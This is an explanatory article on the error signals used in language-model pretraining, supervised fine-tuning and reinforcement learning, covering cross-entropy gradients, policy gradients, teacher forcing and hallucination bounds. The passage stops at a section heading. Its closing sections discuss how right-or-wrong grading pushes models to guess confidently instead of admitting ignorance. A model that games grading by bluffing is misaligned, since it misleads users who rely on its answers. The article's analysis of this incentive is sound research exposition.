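# What error signals next-token prediction, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF train on, and how narrow they are

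## What counts as an error when a language model is trained?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers (billions of them in a current model). Training changes these numbers automatically. A training program compares the model's output with some standard, computes how a small change to each parameter would reduce the mismatch, and makes all the changes at once. It then does the same with the next batch of text. The error signal is the measured quantity from which the program computes the changes.

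Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

"Canberra" might get a large share of the probability and "Sydney" a smaller one. Some also goes to tokens such as "a" or "located", which can also begin good continuations. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest. To produce text, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

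Suppose a training text continues with the token "Canberra". The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Canberra". It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if only that parameter changed. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

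"Error" here means a difference between the model's prediction and the training text, even when the text is wrong. If a careless web page gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the same arithmetic counts the probability on "Canberra" as error and shifts some of it to "Sydney".

### The stages of training in 2026

Developers train a language model in stages, and what counts as an error changes along the way. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training the open model of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in answering requests.

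Mid-training is a looser term than the others. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from NVIDIA for models that write software using tools. Pretraining typically uses passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and contains almost no records of a model using tools. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that follows, consists mostly of synthetic chats, and a very long SFT stage can reduce what the model later gains from reinforcement learning. Between these stages, the NVIDIA team therefore trained on whole code repositories, proposed code changes, build logs and tool-use records, which made up 10 per cent of the data, in passages of up to 256,000 tokens. After 500 billion tokens of this training and identical SFT, one model's score on a multilingual benchmark of software repairs rose from 55.8 to 62.8 per cent. *Mid-Training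 with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for something much smaller, which is further training on a model's own correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with up to 64 solutions per problem. Both procedures occupy the same place in the training sequence and use a next-token loss, but they have little else in common.

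SFT continues training on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating. The response may come from a person or another model.

In reinforcement learning, developers supply prompts but no responses to imitate. The model generates a complete response, called a rollout, and a grader gives it a numerical score, the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is usually a reward model, a second network trained to score responses using people's choices between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics or code. In RLVR, an automatic check grades the response.

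The order within this last phase varies. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an earlier NVIDIA model, puts verifiable rewards first, long software-engineering tasks second (their rollouts are slow to generate and would hold up everything else) and RLHF last. For the successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran SFT, RLVR and RLHF on the larger of two models but only SFT and RLVR on the smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merging the experts into one model at the end. Stages can also repeat. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1 runs SFT and then reinforcement learning twice, and the second SFT round uses the best outputs of the model from the round before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the frontier pipeline as a loop for that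 reason.

### One form for every stage

Different as the stages look, one expression covers the basic update in all of them:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{everything before } y_t)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and *y<sub>t</sub>* for the token at position *t* of some text. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely in its context. The weight *w<sub>t</sub>* is a single number. A positive weight makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A token with a weight of zero adds nothing to the update but still serves as context for later tokens.

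In pretraining, the text is the corpus and every weight is 1, so the size of the correction depends only on the gradient term, which shrinks as the model's probability for the actual token approaches one. In SFT, the text is a demonstration, and engineers usually give the response tokens weight 1 and the prompt tokens weight 0 so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. They call this masking. Singhal and colleagues also masked tool replies during mid-training, because including them in training made the model worse after SFT.

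Reinforcement learning takes a little more work to fit in, because its objective mentions no target text. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average of *R(y)* over the responses *y* that the model generates for a prompt *x*. The obstacle is that the grader sits outside the model, and nobody can differentiate through a person's opinion or a suite of software tests. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard way round it. Changing the parameters does not change the reward of any given response, only how often the model generates it, so the gradient has to act on the probabilities alone. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

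$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a training program can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and multiplying each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the expression takes the common form, with the reward as the weight on every token. This is the basic policy gradient ("policy" means the model being trained).

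With raw rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient estimates are noisy and no response ever gets a negative weight. Engineers therefore subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. If the baseline does not depend on the response being scored, subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout scored than expected. Simpler algorithms give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older and more elaborate, trains an extra network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

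| Stage | Who wrote the text | What sets the weight | What counts as a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, mid-training | Mostly the authors of web pages, books and code | Fixed at 1, or 0 where developers mask a token | Low probability on the token that comes next in the text |
| SFT | A person or another model, as a demonstration | Fixed at 1 on the response, usually 0 on the prompt | Low probability on the next token of the demonstration |
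| Reinforcement learning | The model in training | The reward, usually minus a baseline | A response that scores below the baseline |

For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", pretraining counts an error when the training text continues with words to which the model assigned low probability. SFT does the same with the demonstrated answer. In reinforcement learning, the model might generate "Sydney" and receive a low reward, and training then lowers the probability of "Sydney". Unless another rollout contains "Canberra", that update doesn't identify the right answer. According to RRV and colleagues, the probability taken from "Sydney" goes mainly to other tokens that were already likely.

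Several groups have arrived at this common form independently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls the weight a "gradient coefficient" and lists it as 1 for SFT. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of the context from the source of the token that the update makes more or less likely, which the table above combines. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, concluding that the separation into stages is a convention. For right-or-wrong rewards, it gives each wrong rollout weight 0 and each correct one the reciprocal of the success rate. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, each of the four gets weight 4, and if none pass, the prompt contributes nothing. This makes reinforcement learning equivalent to next-token training on the model's own correct answers, so it can run in the same batches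 as corpus text. When Song and colleagues mixed the sources this way in a small model (124 million parameters, trained from scratch on reasoning puzzles), it solved more held-out puzzles than models trained in stages with the same total computation. It is not yet known whether this holds for models a thousand times the size.

Writing the update as a weighted sum of log-probability gradients leaves some things out. Most working algorithms add terms that keep the model from moving too far in one step or drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The formula in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore has one factor that switches off unstable updates and another that divides by a reference probability. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's probabilities, departs further from this form. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports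 distilling the smaller model on a trillion tokens, with nine tenths of the loss measuring distance from a larger model's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens and one tenth coming from the actual next token. The update can still be written as a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, but the sum now covers many candidate tokens at each position, so a good alternative to the token in the text no longer counts as simply wrong.

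### Whose text it is

The second column of the table shows whether training is on-policy or off-policy, the division that the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) uses to organise everything after pretraining. Training is on-policy if the current model generated the training text, and off-policy otherwise. SFT on other people's demonstrations is off-policy, and reinforcement learning, at least in its basic form, is on-policy.

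The division matters because a model in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. If a demonstrator never writes "Sydney", the demonstrations don't show how to recover after writing it. Li and colleagues recount that a learner that only imitates can reach situations its training never covered, and that in the worst case its error grows with the square of the number of steps in the task. *DeepSeekMath* gives some direct evidence that the source of the text matters even when the grading stays the same. It reports fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled solutions that reached the correct answer. Early in training, samples from the current model gave about the same results as samples from the starting model. Later, once the two models had diverged, the current model's samples gave clearly better results.

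On-policy text usually comes with one reward for a whole rollout, while SFT has a target at every token. On-policy distillation combines on-policy text with a signal at every token, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* recommends it for that reason. The student model generates the text, and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The token's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's, which is positive when the teacher's probability is higher. The merging step in *DeepSeek-V4* works on this principle.

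### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call these signals narrow can mean three separate things.

People who call a training signal narrow may mean that it carries few bits per example. A rollout can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, but a right-or-wrong check provides at most one bit of information about it.

People who call an error signal narrow may mean that it registers few kinds of mistake. Suppose a model completes a prompt about Australia's capital with "Canberra, which has been the capital since 1788", and an automatic check looks only for the word "Canberra". The response passes despite the false date. If its reward is above the baseline, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm makes every token in the response more likely, including those in the date.

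Or they may mean that the target is only a proxy for what the developers want. Corpus text stands in for truth and good sense, a demonstration for competence, and a reward for quality. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the algorithms treat the reward signal as completely reliable, though nobody can guarantee that it is. For example, it reports that about 20 per cent of the marks are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked individual steps of mathematical solutions.

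How much information an error signal carries is separate from whether it trains the model toward the right target. A corpus full of pages that call Sydney the capital of Australia would supply plenty of bits but teach the model a false answer. A checker for formal proofs may return a single bit and still measure very nearly what a mathematician wants.

Even a narrow error signal usually causes a broad change to the model. The loss on one token has a gradient with an entry for every parameter used in the prediction, which in an ordinary network is nearly all of them. Some models are exceptions. NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3.5 model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, so one token's gradient reaches a fraction of the network, and covering the rest takes a batch of many tokens. Developers can also freeze parts of a model. But by default, a correction to "The capital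 of Australia is" changes parameters that the model also uses for the capital of Canada and for many prompts unrelated to capitals.

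## What does next-token prediction correct, and what does it leave alone?

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1, with nothing left for other tokens. The training text continues with one of the three. Writing *y* for the actual token and substituting the softmax formula turns the loss, which engineers call the cross-entropy loss, into a function of the logits:

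$$L = -\log p(y) = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, *z<sub>v</sub>*. The term −*z<sub>y</sub>* contributes −1 if *v* is the actual token and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the logarithm is *e* raised to *z<sub>v</sub>*, divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability *p(v)* again. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

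where the last symbol equals 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other. The gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the probability that a perfect forecast would have given.

| Token | Predicted probability | Gradient if the text continues with "Canberra" | Gradient if it continues with "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
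| Loss | | 1.20 | 0.51 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry raises the logit. If the text continues with "Canberra", a step of size 1 on the logits would lift "Canberra" from 0.30 to 0.59 and cut "Sydney" to 0.32. If a careless page continues with "Sydney", the same step would lift "Sydney" from 0.60 to 0.74. (A real training program cannot set logits directly. It passes these numbers back through the network by the chain rule to get a gradient for every parameter, and the logits move when the parameters do.)

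Over a whole corpus, training pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, because updates that point in different directions average out. Say that 70 per cent of the passages that begin this way continue with "Canberra", 25 per cent with "Sydney" and 5 per cent with "Melbourne". The average gradient on each logit is then the predicted probability of that word minus its frequency, which is zero only when the two are equal. The average loss falls from 1.09 to 0.75 nats (about 1.08 bits) and stays there, because the remaining loss comes from the variation in the text itself.

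The model can improve on these frequencies only by using more of the context. If the pages that get Australia's capital wrong also have spelling mistakes, the loss falls further when the model predicts "Sydney" after bad spelling and "Canberra" after good spelling. A model that does this has learned the capital and something about who gets it wrong, but it will still produce "Sydney" when a prompt looks like one of the pages with the error.

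### Every token counts the same

A medical text gives a dose of "50" milligrams, and the model assigned "50" a probability of 0.2. A few lines later the text has "however", which the model also assigned 0.2, with most of the rest on "but". The loss is 1.61 for both tokens and the gradient on the actual token's logit is −0.8 for both, although a reader would call the dose prediction dangerous and the "however" prediction perfectly good.

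Every token's loss has a weight of 1, so a token's importance has no effect on the correction. If the whole point of a 200-token passage depends on one token, reducing that token's loss from 1.20 to zero lowers the passage's average loss by 0.006. Developers can shift the balance between texts by choosing which ones to include in the corpus.

Some of the loss also comes from tokens that nobody could predict. If a text reports the toss of a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 0.5 for each side, and the loss is 0.69 every time. The gradient is −0.5 on the side that came up and +0.5 on the other. Over many tosses these updates cancel, but within a single batch they are mixed with the useful corrections, and the gradient calculation treats both the same way. A large model that trains on the same page repeatedly can lower its loss on the coin by memorising the result, but this doesn't help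 it predict the next toss.

### How a late token trains earlier computation

The name "next-token prediction" is slightly misleading because it describes the target and not how far ahead the training can reach. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, computes a set of internal numbers at each position in the text and uses them in its computations at later positions. The prediction at token 50 therefore depends on what the network computed at token 10. When the program passes the error at token 50 back through the network, some of it reaches token 10 and changes the parameters used there. Training can therefore preserve a computation at token 10 that is useless for predicting token 11 because it improves a prediction forty tokens later.

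*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests how much this happens in practice. A transformer's internal state at one position contains information that later positions use, and the paper considers two explanations. In "pre-caching", gradients from later tokens have taught the model to compute things it does not yet need. In "breadcrumbs", the features most useful for the present token happen to be useful for later ones as well. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models while blocking gradients from later tokens to earlier positions, which should make the models perform worse if pre-caching matters. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on a synthetic task built to require preparation. On ordinary language the results fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with the size of the model.

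A later test on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fitted a linear map from the model's internal state at one position to the tokens up to five places later, then checked which features the map relied on. At every distance, pre-cached features contributed less than features that served the immediate prediction. This is good evidence about ordinary text at short range, but it doesn't settle what happens over a paragraph, and a linear map can only detect what the network stores in a simple form.

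Researchers at Anthropic have found something closer to planning in a model writing rhymed verse. Before the model reached the end of a line, its internal state represented candidate rhyme words, and altering that representation changed the line. The model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone. But next-token training does have a gradient path that could produce such behaviour.

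### Does predicting text require modelling what produced it?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described text as a shadow of the processes that caused it, so that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. This is the main reason to expect broad learning from a narrow signal.

A model can memorise that "eighteen" follows "Nine plus nine makes", but it can't memorise every sum in every textbook, so at some point a circuit that adds becomes an easier way to lower the loss. The results section of a scientific paper is harder to predict than a sum, because putting high probability on the actual numbers requires some grasp of what the experiment would find. In a detective story, the name that completes the final accusation depends on clues scattered through the book.

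The loss doesn't limit a model to matching the humans who wrote its training text, because predicting a text can be far harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list a large number and then its two prime factors. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Authors also spend hours revising text that a model has to predict in one pass.

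Much of this is right, but it is an argument about what would lower the loss, and people often treat it as an argument about what training will find. If two people play rock-paper-scissors and one of them sees the other's move beforehand in a strongly encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. That is extremely hard, so a player trained on this game will win a third of the time, as in the ordinary game. The same thing will happen with the list of primes. Every line produces an error signal, but no small change to the parameters makes the network better at factoring, so it learns to produce plausible-looking digits. What a model learns depends on which improvements its architecture and training can reach, and its limited capacity goes to the patterns that lower the loss most for the capacity they use. Addition is well within reach, but we have to find out by experiment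 whether any particular scientific insight is too.

Even a perfectly trained base model would predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a good predictor will go on to explain that no cure exists, because people who write sentences like this in the corpus mostly do. Even if the model's parameters encoded enough biochemistry to work out a cure, writing it down would be a bad prediction. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, since texts that claim to come from 2050 are mostly fiction. At first, a model's statements become truer as its predictions improve, because so much of what people write is true. This stops where the writers are wrong or nobody has yet written the answer.

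This objection applies more to what a model will generate than to what it learns. If the knowledge is in the parameters, later training might get the model to use it. The order in which people write things down can also lead a model to generate something better than typical text. Records of chess games often give the result before the moves, so after "White wins" a model should predict a winner's moves, which will on average be better than typical play.

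A pretraining corpus is also a fixed set of observations from a very large number of authors, and many different accounts of, say, human motivation could explain the same sentences. Scientists can run experiments to rule out some of these accounts, but a model in pretraining can't, so even an ideal learner would stay uncertain about causes that the text doesn't determine.

Training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that its internal computation must be shallow. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares that inference with the claim that people solving equations are really just trying to reproduce, because evolution selected their brains for reproduction. Its main example comes from Anthropic's study of how the model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents its position in the current line as a point on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares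 it with the line's length by rotating one curve against another. Nobody designed this mechanism; it arose in training because it lowered the loss. But if training keeps whatever lowers the loss, it will keep a shortcut as readily as an understanding of the problem.

### Teacher forcing and a path-finding test

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, regardless of what it would have generated itself. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training efficient because the program can compute the loss at every position in a text at once. It also means that the model learns to continue an answer only from a correct beginning.

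The usual complaint about this arrangement is that errors accumulate when the trained model has to continue its own text. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this complaint assumes training has produced a good next-token predictor, and they built a task on which training fails to produce one.

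The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central start node. The node at the end of one path is the goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start and the goal. The answer is the sequence of nodes between them. Node labels are random numbers, so the model has to learn a method rather than memorise a map. Each node except the start has exactly one node before it, so an easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and then write it out in reverse.

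Suppose there are five paths and the correct answer runs 12, 47, 83, 5, 60, with 12 as the start and 60 as the goal. When the model learns to predict 83, teacher forcing has already put 47 in its input. It only needs to find the connection that begins with 47 and copy the number at the other end. The same trick gives 5 and 60, without any planning or use of the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

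The trick doesn't work for 47, because five connections lead out of the start. Predicting that one token requires the whole plan. Once the model has learned to copy, it predicts the other tokens with probabilities close to 1, so their gradients are close to zero. For 47, it spreads its probability over the five neighbours of the start, with a loss of log 5, or 1.61. Every example then produces a gradient of −0.8 on the right neighbour and +0.2 on each of the others. But these gradients cancel across examples unless the network already computes something that distinguishes the right neighbour.

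It could in principle find the backward method by chance. But the method has several steps, and one wrong step makes the final answer useless, so a partly correct method doesn't reduce the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples for each type of graph and tested on new graphs of the same shape. They trained a small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent design) from scratch, and also used GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer from 2019. The models fitted the training examples perfectly on most graphs, but on new graphs they did no better than choosing a path at random. The percentages of correct paths for GPT-2 Large were as follows.

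| Paths from the start | Nodes on each path, counting the start | Ordinary next-token training | Answer written in reverse | Trained to predict all answer tokens at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

To confirm that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first move. The models followed that path to its end in more than 95 per cent of cases, wherever it led. The exception was the graphs with twenty paths, where the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

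The two right-hand columns show what was missing. Writing the answer in reverse puts the goal first, and then every token follows from the one before by a single lookup. All the information was in the original training text as well, in an order that hid it. (Direction matters for facts too: a model trained on "A is B" often fails to supply "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse.)

The last column removes the teacher. Ordinary training maximises

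$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x,\, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

for an answer *r* to a prompt *x*. In "teacherless" training, a meaningless placeholder, written $ here, replaces every answer token in the input:

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x,\, \$, \ldots, \$)$$

The targets stay the same, but the model now has nothing to copy from. The easiest token to work out is the node just before the goal, then the one before that, and on the five-path graphs GPT-2 Large did learn the later tokens earlier in training. Each later token supervised one step of the backward method, so the model had learned most of the method by the time it got to the first token.

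The remedy failed on long paths and on graphs with many branches. Of the two models trained from scratch, only the transformer learned anything this way, and only on the simplest graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the remedy worked inconsistently, but accepts the results as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan caution that they have no formal proof, did not test large models, and do not know whether ordinary text generation has the same problem. A model that had seen worked examples of path-finding in pretraining might well succeed.

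As of 2026, the experiment is best treated as a historical result whose underlying mechanism still applies. Current models usually generate reasoning before they answer, and a model that first wrote out the path from the goal back to the start would have no difficult token to predict. But to learn this, it would need training data that contains such reasoning, or a later stage of training that rewards it. Novels don't come with the author's notes, and Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained only on finished stories will learn to resolve a plot from the hints already on the page, but will not learn that the author planted those hints to prepare the resolution. Nobody has tested this directly.

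### Multi-token prediction after 2024

The path-finding task has one right answer, but tasks that require planning often have many good answers. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies tasks where the model has to produce something new and valid. In one task, each training example lists two siblings and then their parent, drawn from a hidden family tree, and the model has to generate correct triples that did not occur in training. The paper compares this to writing a pun, where the writer needs to have the link between two unrelated words in mind before starting the sentence.

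The natural way to make a triple is to pick a parent and then two of its children. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the parent last, when both children are already visible, so that prediction is trivial. The model still has to learn which children go together. For 100 parents with ten children each, learning the family tree takes on the order of 1,000 facts, and learning the pairs takes on the order of 10,000. Next-token training therefore needs far more data than it should, though it doesn't fail here as it did on the star graphs. A model that lacks the data repeats examples it has memorised.

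Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct from one another and absent from the training set. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, adding a teacherless objective to the ordinary one raised this share on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two that involve finding connections in a hidden graph. Most of the gain came from reduced memorisation. The other two tasks involve constructing a set of connections that forms a line or a circle. No token in these tasks naturally comes before the others, so reordering the text would not have helped.

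Diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several rounds, also beat next-token transformers of similar size, by up to five times. Teacherless training helped small transformers little or not at all, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite work in which a different form of multi-token prediction made models of about 300 million parameters worse.

The advantage is much smaller outside these artificial tasks. When the same group trained models to summarise news articles, predicting several tokens at once made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at a given quality on one dataset, but not reliably on another. They expect the gap on their own tasks to narrow as the training set grows, and they make no claim about models that go on to reinforcement learning. The results suggest that training on next-token loss can waste much of the information in a text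 when the plan behind the text is visible only in the whole, and that predicting several tokens at once recovers some of it. No one yet knows how often natural text has that structure.

### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

Next-token loss can fail to teach a model to plan or to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a widely used open model for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to give the date only if it was known. The model gave three different wrong dates. Their explanation for such plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", would hold even if every sentence in the training corpus were true.

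If a person's birthday never appears in the corpus, the model can still learn from other people's birthdays that a date belongs where the birthday would go. Nothing in the corpus favors one date over another for this person, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives each of the 365 days the same probability. A date sampled from that prediction will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Pretraining doesn't penalize these errors, because it scores only the model's predictions of existing text.

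Kalai and colleagues make this general by comparing generation with a sorting test. Half the items in the test are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods, drawn at random from a set of size |E|. Any language model can take the test, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The result, for |V| valid statements, is

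$$\text{generation error} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The bound adds together the falsehoods the model generates from above and below the test's probability threshold, 1/|E|. If a fraction *f* of the falsehoods pass as valid, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|. Together they hold more than *f* of the model's total probability, so the model will generate one of them at least that often. If true statements making up a fraction *g* of the training text fail the test, about the same fraction *g* of a calibrated model's output falls below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest must be falsehoods. In total, falsehoods make up at least about *f* + *g* − |V|/|E| of the model's output, where *f* + *g* is twice the error on the sorting test.

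For questions about birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The other correction, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold. If statements above the threshold make up 80 per cent of the training text but 90 per cent of what the model generates, δ is 0.1. Cross-entropy keeps δ small because, whenever it isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, and training tends to find an improvement that simple. The Australian example showed the same pull toward the frequencies in the text.

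For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate that one could estimate from a corpus. If facts that appear exactly once make up 20 per cent of the examples of their kind, a calibrated base model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of such questions wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once indicates how many the corpus missed altogether, not because the model forgets what it has read only once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who keeps meeting new species can infer that many more remain unseen. Alan Turing devised this estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, already contained a version of the bound, and the 2025 paper extends it to prompts and to models that can decline to answer. The exact theorem subtracts a further term that shrinks as the number of examples grows, from about 12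 percentage points for a million examples to 1.5 for 100 million.

Rare facts are only one cause of errors. The same open model, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Spelling isn't arbitrary, but the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

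The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly, which is the trade-off the bound describes. Developers can and do accept worse calibration after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

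Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the confident guesses that finished models still make. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

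"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. If a model is 60 per cent sure of "Sydney", its expected score for answering is 0.6 under the usual rule, which has no deduction, and 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 under the proposed one. Under the proposed rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.9.

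This half of the paper has weaker support than the mathematics of pretraining. A benchmark affects a model indirectly, through developers who tune for it or through rewards that use the same right-or-wrong rule, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which new grading reduced the number of false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case against right-or-wrong grading and adds that reward models which favour long, confident answers also encourage guessing, but it doesn't test the argument. The argument does establish that better tools won't remove the incentive to guess. A model with a search engine will look up more birthdays correctly, but when the search finds nothing, the usual grading still favours a guess.

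## What does supervised fine-tuning add to the signal?

A base model that reads "What is the capital of Australia?" may well continue with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets it to answer, and it does so with the same loss as pretraining. Only the text changes, along with the choice of which tokens count. For a prompt *x* and a demonstrated response *y*, the loss is

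$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The mask *m<sub>t</sub>* is usually 1 on the response and 0 on the prompt. Where it is 1, the gradient on each logit is the same as in pretraining, so anything new that SFT teaches must come from the demonstrations and the mask.

### One answer to copy

Suppose the demonstration is "It's Canberra." The model gives "The" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, because it would go on to write "The capital is Canberra", and gives "It's" only 0.05, so the loss on that token is 3.00. At the name of the city, the model gives "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, as before, and the loss is 1.20. The loss from the harmless difference in wording is two and a half times the loss from the factual error, and the update pushes "The" down harder than "Sydney".

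*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical dataset has a single reference answer per question. If it had many good answers to each, the differences in wording would average out, and the model would move toward the whole range of answers. *InfoSFT* (2026) adds that even a correct response may be one that an expert would rarely give, so pushing every demonstration's probability toward 1 risks fitting the individual sample.

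The demonstrations also don't include answers marked as wrong. When an update raises the logit of "Canberra", it lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so a false answer and a synonym with the same probability are lowered equally. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) describes a method that samples candidate tokens from the model and penalises those that differ from the demonstration. This adds a negative signal, but the demonstration is still treated as the only right answer, so "The" would count as wrong even if it began a correct answer.

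And because SFT uses teacher forcing, the model gets no practice at continuing from its own wrong turns.

### Mistakes in the context, and the model's own answers

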